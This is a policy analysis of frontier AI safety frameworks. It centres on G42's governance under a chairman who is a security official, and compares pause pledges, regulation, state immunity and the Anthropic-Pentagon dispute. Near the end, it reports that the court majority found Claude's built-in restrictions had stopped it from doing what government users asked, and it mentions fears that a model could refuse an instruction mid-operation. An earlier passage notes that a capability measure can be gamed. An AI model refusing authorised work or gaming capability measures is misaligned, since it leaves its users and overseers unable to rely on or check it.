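Corporate developers also allow exceptions for some customers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR also quotes, let the company give "trusted users" a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic first had to set criteria for choosing these users and show that other controls gave equivalent protection. G42 could adopt a similar rule, but if the customer were an Emirati security agency, the company would have to vet its own chairman's colleagues.

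### The governance board and the people above it

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board, a committee of company officers separate from the board of directors, reviews safety protocols, risk assessments and escalation decisions. At the launch, G42 named four members. Andrew Jackson and Adele O'Herlihy held the two senior posts in responsible AI, Alexander Trafton headed technology risk, and Martin Edelman was the company's chief lawyer.

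Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that developed the Arabic language model Jais. The most prominent person on the safety committee therefore also ran a business that builds models, a combination Holmstrom and Milgrom advise against in their work on dividing tasks. Edelman took part in the directors' meeting that Sheikh Tahnoon chaired at the end of 2025, so at least one member has direct contact with the chairman. This could make it easier for the committee to warn him, or for him to convey his wishes to the committee.

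On paper, the governance board answers to the G42 Executive Leadership Committee. It refers serious breaches of the framework to that committee, and both bodies receive detailed test results at least every six months. The board's members are company officers whom their superiors could presumably reassign, and top executives normally answer to the directors. This ordinary chain of command suggests that the board ultimately answers to the chairman, Tahnoon, though the extracts about the board do not mention him.

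The wording of G42's halting clause gives nobody an express power to waive it. But the governance board can propose a change to the framework and the Executive Leadership Committee can approve it, so the company could lower its requirements and be in compliance a day later. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had stricter rules for such changes. The directors had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish the new text, with a log of the differences, before it took effect.

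G42's other promises would make a quiet breach harder. It says it will carry out internal audits, commission an external review every year and let employees report breaches anonymously. On its website, G42 also promises annual transparency reports and sets out three phases for implementing the framework, the last beginning after 12 months. Outsiders can easily check whether a report has appeared, which makes these promises more useful than most.

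Outsiders cannot easily check whether a developer's report is complete. None of the twelve developers that SaferAI studied, G42 included, promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. G42 seeks external advice on its tests and safeguards only "as deemed appropriate". It does promise to give "more detailed information" to the UAE government, but its chairman is part of that government.

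### How corporate developers word the same promise

G42's clauses look fairly ordinary beside those of the large American developers. The comparison below uses the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Developer | When it must stop | Who decides | A way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Restrict deployment if safeguards fall short; pause development if security does | The governance board reviews; senior executives approve changes to the framework | Change the framework |
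| OpenAI | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate | Accept the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | An unnamed "governance function" | Point to similar security at other companies |
| Microsoft | Pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Executive officers or their delegates | Judge that the risk is low enough |

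Microsoft's clause is the plainest, and it is broader than G42's because it calls for stopping both development and deployment if even one risk can't be managed. OpenAI's clause is firm about stopping development but applies only at the highest capability level OpenAI defines. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, makes recommendations that its leaders are free to ignore. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils with a role in these decisions but now names none.

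In every case, executives who have commercial reasons to go ahead also have a large say in whether to stop. At OpenAI, but not at G42, a safety committee of directors can review the executives' decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Copying this at G42 would not help much, because Tahnoon chairs the board. It might help if Microsoft's Brad Smith and Silver Lake's Egon Durban sat on the committee and the company's rules let the committee block a release by itself.

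Developers can also use competition to justify setting aside their commitments. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed themselves to consider how much risk their models added to what competitors had already created. A security official could make the same argument about a rival state, with the added advantage that he might say the evidence about the rival was secret.

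### What G42's good marks show

The SaferAI study is the most detailed comparison of these documents, and G42 came third in it. Its 65 criteria draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped under four equally weighted headings. Anthropic came first with 34%, for a policy it has since replaced, and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind and above the median of 18%.

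| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |

G42 ranks high because of its governance score, which was the second highest. Without the governance category, it would average about 20% and rank fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23% each. Governance is also the part of the framework for which the chairman's other job matters most.

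G42's marks on individual governance criteria suggest that it has described good governance arrangements below its top executives but almost no oversight above them. It scored 90% for having a risk committee of managers, where the median was zero, and 90% for external audits, for letting staff speak up, and for sharing information with industry and government. But it was one of nine developers that scored 10% or less for a risk committee of directors, and one of ten that scored zero for an oversight body outside the board.

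SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses in footnotes. The researchers were not necessarily lenient. They gave G42's halting clause only 25%, half the mark that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI received, because a failure of deployment safeguards does not stop development. More likely, SaferAI advised G42 to include the features that SaferAI considers important, and later gave marks for them. The framework may still be good, but its score is weaker evidence of that.

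The researchers scored the companies' written frameworks and did not check whether the companies followed them. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the documentation its framework had led people to expect. Developers outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies, or that companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation fits G42 quite well.

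A good score for a dual-hatted developer therefore shows that it knows what a serious framework contains and was willing to publish one. This has some value because employees and outsiders can compare specific promises with the company's conduct, which makes them more likely to detect a breach. The score is little help in judging whether anyone would punish a breach or how much the chairman might gain from one. None of the marks takes account of the chairman's government post, so G42's score would stay the same if Tahnoon resigned as national security adviser.

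### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. This matters because a developer might withhold a model from the public and keep it for official work. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

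The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That alone would hardly trouble G42, in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. An investigation might do more damage, by exposing test results or frightening American partners. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law makes it harder for a developer to break a commitment secretly, but the developer can still withdraw one by amending its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

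SB 53 applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Abu Dhabi developers may not have trained anything that large. A common estimate multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. For Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, this gives

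6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about 4% of the Californian threshold. Later models may be much bigger, especially as new data centres open in the UAE.

If G42 crossed the threshold, its headquarters in Abu Dhabi would not necessarily exempt it from SB 53. A Californian court would need some connection between the company and the state, and G42 has had one, because it trained Jais on a supercomputer in Santa Clara that it built with the American chip company Cerebras. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the US federal government and lets developers redact published documents to protect US national security, but it makes no such exceptions for the UAE's armed forces or secrets.

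### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, this penalty is much more serious than California's.

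Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Unlike G42's clause, this promise requires them to stop development if the risk is unacceptable, whatever its source. They also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, so an outside body they did not choose reads their reports. A company that does not sign still has the duties in the Act but must show in another way that it meets them.

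These rules appear to influence what companies write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts risks under the same four headings as the Code: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. G42's framework has thresholds for only some of these risks.

The Act does not apply to AI systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The exclusion refers to systems, so its effect on an underlying general-purpose model is less clear. If G42 sold a model to European businesses and adapted it for the Emirati armed forces, the Act would still apply to the European version. It would almost certainly not apply to a separate model that G42 built for those forces and never offered in Europe. European law therefore covers the company's commercial products much better than a secret military model, where a security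 official would be most tempted to break a promise.

### Could G42 claim state immunity?

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally makes foreign states immune from lawsuits in American courts. The immunity extends to a state's "agencies and instrumentalities", which include companies in which the state owns a majority of the shares. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the state must own the majority directly, so shares it holds through another company do not count. A company can also qualify as an "organ" of the state, for example because the state created it for a public purpose and supervises it closely.

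The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, would probably qualify as part of the state. G42 would find it harder to qualify, because it has private investors and no public list of shareholders that would settle the question. Tahnoon's chairmanship does not make the company part of the state, and neither would shares that he owned personally. In this respect, a developer chaired by a security official may be easier to sue than one owned by the state.

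Under the commercial-activity exception, even a company that qualifies for immunity can be sued over its business in the United States, or over business elsewhere that has a direct effect there. Courts look at the nature of the activity and ignore its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), Argentina argued that it had issued bonds to stabilise its currency, but the Supreme Court ruled that this was commercial because private parties issue bonds too. By the same reasoning, selling access to an AI model is commercial even if the seller's aim is to strengthen the UAE, while using the model to spy on an enemy is not, because spying on an enemy is a sovereign activity.

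Since *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010), the immunity of individual officials such as Tahnoon has depended on older judge-made law, under which courts give weight to the US State Department's opinion. He would have a good claim to immunity for acts as national security adviser and a weaker one for acts as chairman of a company. If he told G42 to hand over a model, the two sides might argue for years about whether he did so as adviser or as chairman.

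Winning such a case would not guarantee payment. In 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion over the hoarding of protective equipment early in the Covid-19 pandemic. An appeals court had allowed only that claim, under the commercial-activity exception. China did not defend the case and refused to recognise the judgment. The analogy is limited, because that was a public health dispute between hostile parties. G42 would have much more reason to appear in court and pay, since it depends on American chips and partners.

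The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, a remedy that does not depend on collecting money. Withdrawal would hurt a company with many European customers, but it would not affect a model that G42 had supplied only to the Emirati state.

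## The record of promises kept, missed and withdrawn

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks before the French summit of February 2025. This is the easiest of their promises for outsiders to check, because they only need to see whether each company has posted a framework on its website. Soon after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, concluded that most of the 16 original signatories had fallen short, including Mistral, Meta and xAI.

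### Who published a framework

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The table sorts the developers named in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by who owns and leads them.

| Governance | Published a safety framework | Published something narrower | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate (17) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral |
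| State-owned (1) | | | Technology Innovation Institute (TII) |
| Dual-hatted (1) | G42 | | |
| Unclear (1) | | | Zhipu |

IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined just days before the summit (MLex, 2025), so they had little time to meet the deadline. MiniMax and 01.AI count as corporate here because they are privately owned, although the Chinese state may have other ways of directing them.

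Eleven of the 17 corporate developers published a framework, compared with one of the other three signatories. But if the 12 publishers had been chosen at random from the 20 signatories, there would be about a 34% chance that at most one of those three was among them. Only one of the two Abu Dhabi signatories published, but that contrast is even weaker evidence, because there is a 51% chance that exactly one of any two signatories picked at random published.

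Nationality better distinguishes the companies that published from those that did not. Nine of the 11 American signatories published, compared with three of the nine others (Cohere, Naver and G42). None of the three Chinese signatories did. A gap at least this large in the Americans' favour would arise by chance about 4% of the time, but a search through 20 companies for enough different patterns will eventually find one this strong by chance. American companies may also face more questions from journalists, customers and legislators.

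The Seoul text also called for thresholds and a pause pledge covering both development and deployment. In METR's December 2025 comparison, only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both. Amazon and xAI had set no conditions for halting development, and Cohere's framework had none of the three elements. METR recorded whether each element was present, not how strong it was, so the comparison makes G42's framework look stronger than it is, because its halting clause has gaps. Still, G42, whose chairman is a security official, did better in this comparison than most private companies.

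The list had changed little by mid-2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, drew on evidence available up to 3 June and found that neither Mistral nor Zhipu (now Z.ai) had published a framework. A later search found none from TII. The last firm information on 01.AI, Inflection and MiniMax dates from December 2025.

Mistral's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that private ownership makes a developer keep its word. In October 2026 Mistral previewed Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that it called state-of-the-art among open models for cybersecurity work. It said it would release the weights by the end of the month, and on 29 October Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release of its latest model. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a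 framework, so it may have one that the public can't see. An unpublished framework would be useful for safety but would not meet the Seoul promise, which was to publish.

TII builds much smaller models. Its Falcon H1R, released openly in January 2026, has seven billion parameters, according to Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026). TII's promise to publish had a fixed date and didn't depend on having a dangerous model, though the institute might reasonably think that such a small model needs no elaborate safeguards. TII's leaders do talk about safety. Ray O Johnson, whom Computer Weekly identified as the institute's chief executive, described Abu Dhabi's research as "safe, transparent and sovereign by design".

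### G42's follow-through

G42 published its framework on time and set itself a timetable. In the first six months, to August 2025, it would set up governance structures, basic security protocols and definitions of dangerous capabilities. By February 2026, it would expand its safeguards, monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. After that, it promised continuous improvement and outside collaboration, but these promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether it has broken them.

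Most of the evidence on whether it kept to this comes from G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), which it published that October.

| Promise | Due | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Governance structures | August 2025 | Four bodies on paper by October 2025, the most senior of them "ready to actively engage" |
| Anonymous reporting of breaches | No date | A hotline that an outside company runs |
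| Red-teaming and monitoring | February 2026 | G42 says it requires red-teaming; no results for either danger threshold |
| Transparency report | Every year | The first in October 2025 |
| External review | Every year | Still a plan in October 2025; two searches found no completed review |

Much of the transparency report covers procedure. G42 describes a purchasing checklist of more than 40 questions and leaderboards that rank Arabic and medical models, and says that 92% of its full-time staff have taken a course covering AI risks and ethics. But the chapter on testing gives no results from the biological or cyber tests in the framework, although G42 had said in February that the report would include "key safety insights and risk assessments". A reader can't tell whether the company has run those tests on any model.

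This could have an innocent explanation, since G42's framework lets the company presume models safe if they do badly enough on public benchmarks, and perhaps all of its models do. In that case, G42 could have said so in a sentence. The report also repeats the launch claim that the framework has a threshold for autonomous decision-making, though the framework G42 published eight months earlier has none.

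G42 did more on governance. It put a new Executive Council at the top of its safety structure. The council takes its authority from the chief executive, Peng Xiao, and reports to the board of directors, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. G42 has therefore documented a route from its safety staff to the security official, which readers of the framework previously had to infer. The governance board that G42 announced in February became a committee that also reviews "sensitive" uses of AI.

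G42 strengthened its promise in 2025, at least on paper. Under the new procedures, a committee reviews the risks of each project before development starts. If it finds them too high and the team cannot reduce them, "the project does not proceed". This is firmer than the framework's halting clause, which pauses development only when the weights are not secure enough.

According to the same report, a business leader who expects to break the Responsible AI Policy must ask for approval in advance, and G42 can grant temporary exceptions. The frontier framework is one of 23 initiatives through which the company carries out that policy, so an exception might extend to it. Large companies often have such a process, and it is better than letting managers quietly ignore a rule. But G42 did not say in the report who approves exceptions, or promise to publish them. If the Emirati security services urgently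 wanted a model, an exception would be a convenient way to supply it without changing the framework.

G42 also wrote that oversight "lies with the UAE Ministry of AI", but this doesn't show whether a minister would dare to check the company.

An external review would be worth more. G42 promised one every year, so the first was due around February 2026. In October 2025 the company was still writing that it "will conduct" such audits. Two searches found no completed review, but G42 could have commissioned one and kept the results private, since its announcement did not promise to publish them.

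The transparency report was the most recent document on a February 2026 copy of G42's *Publications* page. A second report was due in October 2026, and it is unclear whether G42 met that date. So far G42 has visibly kept the promises that were easy to keep, but there is no public evidence that it has kept those that would let outsiders find a problem.

### Lapses at corporate developers

Private companies set a low standard for comparison. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it failed to provide a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and limits.

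By the summer of 2026, xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh of nine in the Future of Life Institute's index. Seven outside experts grade the companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' survey answers. They found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision, so the thresholds were "effectively non-binding". For the first time since the first edition, xAI did not answer the survey.

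The index covers seven of the Seoul signatories. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | State of the framework in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Published, mostly in operation |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Published, partly in operation |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Published, partly in operation |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | Published, mostly in operation |
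| Zhipu | 0.88 | D− | Not published |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Published, partly in operation |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not published |

A published framework is a poor guide to how a company behaves. Two years after Seoul, three of the five companies with a framework were still putting it into practice. Anthropic says its own is mostly in operation, but the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. Zhipu hadn't published a framework, yet it scored higher overall than xAI, which the reviewers attributed largely to Chinese regulation.

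The better-scoring companies had lapses too. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its model's dangers "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index. Such trials compare people's performance on a dangerous task with and without the model. This may not breach the Seoul text, which lets developers decide which tests are appropriate, but it means that several companies with a threshold about helping novices had not directly measured how much their latest model helps novices.

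Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Those bans were separate from the Seoul commitments, but dropping them is relevant to G42 because corporate developers now have military customers, who may want a dangerous model as much as a security official would. Those customers don't chair the developers' boards, however, as a security official does at G42.

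G42 and TII are not in the index, because the institute selects companies mainly by how capable their models are. Journalists and researchers also watch them less closely than they watch OpenAI or xAI. A shorter list of known lapses in Abu Dhabi is therefore weak evidence of better conduct. The fairest comparison for G42's silence about test results is probably Mistral, which also trails the American leaders and which the reviewers gave a failing grade on risk assessment.

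### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. One of its capability thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic pledged to hold it back or stop developing it further. The pledge applied even if no other developer did the same, although by 2025 the policy let Anthropic consider the risks competitors had already created.

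Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, replaced this commitment with a weaker one. According to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, and whether it does so depends on its competitors.

Anthropic cited a real collective action problem. If it stopped alone while OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies carried on, models with the same dangerous abilities would still arrive, perhaps a few months later. Anthropic would lose revenue, staff and influence over how others build AI, and a less careful developer might take the lead. On this view, a unilateral pause would weaken the company that cares most about safety without making the world safer.

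But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it still made the pledge. It later had more to lose by keeping it, as Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict. Competition would have been a good reason not to sign, but it is a bad reason to withdraw after several years of credit for having signed. A conditional pledge also gives every developer the same excuse. If each will stop only when the others do, all of them can sincerely promise to pause and none of them ever will. The index's reviewers warned of a collective race to the bottom, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

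Some of this criticism reflects the institute's own outlook. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence, so a company that disagrees with the call loses credit. The same reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, partly because it provides for third parties to check the company's compliance and review its risk reports. Anthropic also changed its policy openly, in a numbered version that people could compare with the last, which is much better than breaking the old one in secret.

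Other leading developers moved in the same direction. The index's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided an earlier pause commitment, that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements if competitors lowered theirs, and that Meta had also backslid. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and the institute credits the company with adding coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models it uses only internally. A revision can therefore broaden a framework while also weakening it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

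Six developers had frameworks with thresholds and both halting conditions in December 2025. Four of them have weakened their pledges. The index did not assess the other two, Microsoft and G42. In February 2026, G42's publications page listed its original framework and no revision.

Anthropic weakened its pledge when its models were approaching the point where keeping it might require major sacrifices. There is no sign that any G42 model has come close to that point, so the comparison does not show that G42 is more reliable. Anthropic's case does show that a pause pledge offers little assurance, even from a company with a strong reputation for safety.

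### Proposals to slow down together

A company that would lose too much by pausing alone might still agree to pause with others. Within days of each other in the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that every such offer was heavily conditional. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. Nobody had said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

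In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out a plan for legislation. The plan would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

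Because the US government doesn't run Anthropic, this plan would give the company the outside enforcer that its own policy lacked. The same law in the UAE would restrain G42 much less. Evaluators inside the laboratory would help more, if they came from abroad and could publish their findings.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would agree on the limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower.

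Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and can get much better at tasks such as hacking without getting better at predicting text. The objection matters even more for a secretive developer, which could report a modest figure for a dangerous model while outsiders had no way to run the test.

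No state-linked developer is among the prominent supporters of these plans. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) named Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who all lead corporate developers, as backers of Amodei's September call. It is unclear whether G42 or TII has taken a position. But Zhipu's chief executive signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and no leader of the other eight companies in the index did, so ties to a state don't rule out public support for restraint.

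Some private developers have refused. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said his company would not slow down and that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. That suspicion is reasonable, since the leading developers would help design limits that their smaller competitors would also have to obey. It is also a reason to have someone other than the developers do the measuring.

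### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outsiders have few reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, as Brundage (2026) argued in January. METR published an unusually good attempt in November, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, from which METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

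METR also concluded that Anthropic had understated this acceleration in its August risk report. This was a success for outside review, because a nonprofit with no legal powers examined a company's data and publicly contradicted the company. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying more on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress than on what it had observed in current models.

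However, readers of METR's assessment can't check the estimate themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and a safety-minded company should worry about it, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement and Anthropic's choice of what to hide. METR did see the redacted evidence, so it is in a far better position than someone reading a transparency report.

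G42 could limit a similar review by citing national security as well as commercial secrets. METR would also need an invitation from G42, which could end the review at any time.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models in the EU, run its own evaluations and request corrections, all without an invitation from the company. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that access alone will not be enough, because the companies still partly define what "frontier" and "safe" mean and decide when to stop testing. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, where they could watch developers make some of those decisions. For G42, this would cover only the models it offers in Europe. For its other models, outsiders would learn more about G42's tests from even a heavily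 redacted METR assessment than they did from the company's own transparency report.

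## When the US government pressed a private developer

A corporate developer can in principle refuse a demand from its government, because its leaders do not work for the state. Two conflicts between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 show how much this freedom matters in practice. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop its last limits on military use of its Claude models. A few months later, the Commerce Department restricted a new model, Fable 5, that Anthropic considered safe enough for the public.

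### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the lawsuits that followed, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By July 2025 Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than those for the public. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

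That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put a similar clause in every AI contract.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which a hostile power might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

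Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

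Hegseth's formal designation is dated 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed.

### Who should limit military use?

The government's argument starts with accountability. Americans elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, but nobody elected Amodei. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the law still limits what the armed forces can do. If every supplier added limits of its own, officers would have to follow private rules that differed from one product to the next, and a company that disliked a particular war could write a rule against it. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in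 real time to get an exception, which would be a terrible procedure for a commander with minutes to respond to an attack.

The Pentagon also said it could not trust the product. At a July hearing, its lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot inspect them the way it inspects hardware. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, feared that a company that objected to a mission would go beyond complaining and "manipulate the software" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). A model could also refuse an instruction mid-operation without anyone at the company intending it.

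Anthropic had a separate reason for each restriction. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would be a weak limit. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

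The government is right that a company should not decide how a democracy fights its wars, but that does not oblige a company to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail. Hegseth had other suppliers, as he pointed out himself, and could have ended the contract. His argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to bar an aircraft manufacturer's accountants from using Claude.

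### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order to the agencies. The government appealed, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which on 8 April refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes both passages.

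On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first and had gone beyond what the law allowed. The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memorandum, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot alter, access or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, and cannot see what users type. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had threatened to declare the company essential under the Defense Production Act, had kept negotiating after the ban and were discussing work with Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

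Michael nevertheless announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. His claim had some basis, because Lin's ruling did not cover the designation before the D.C. Circuit.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's observation that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused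 a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. It concluded that the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

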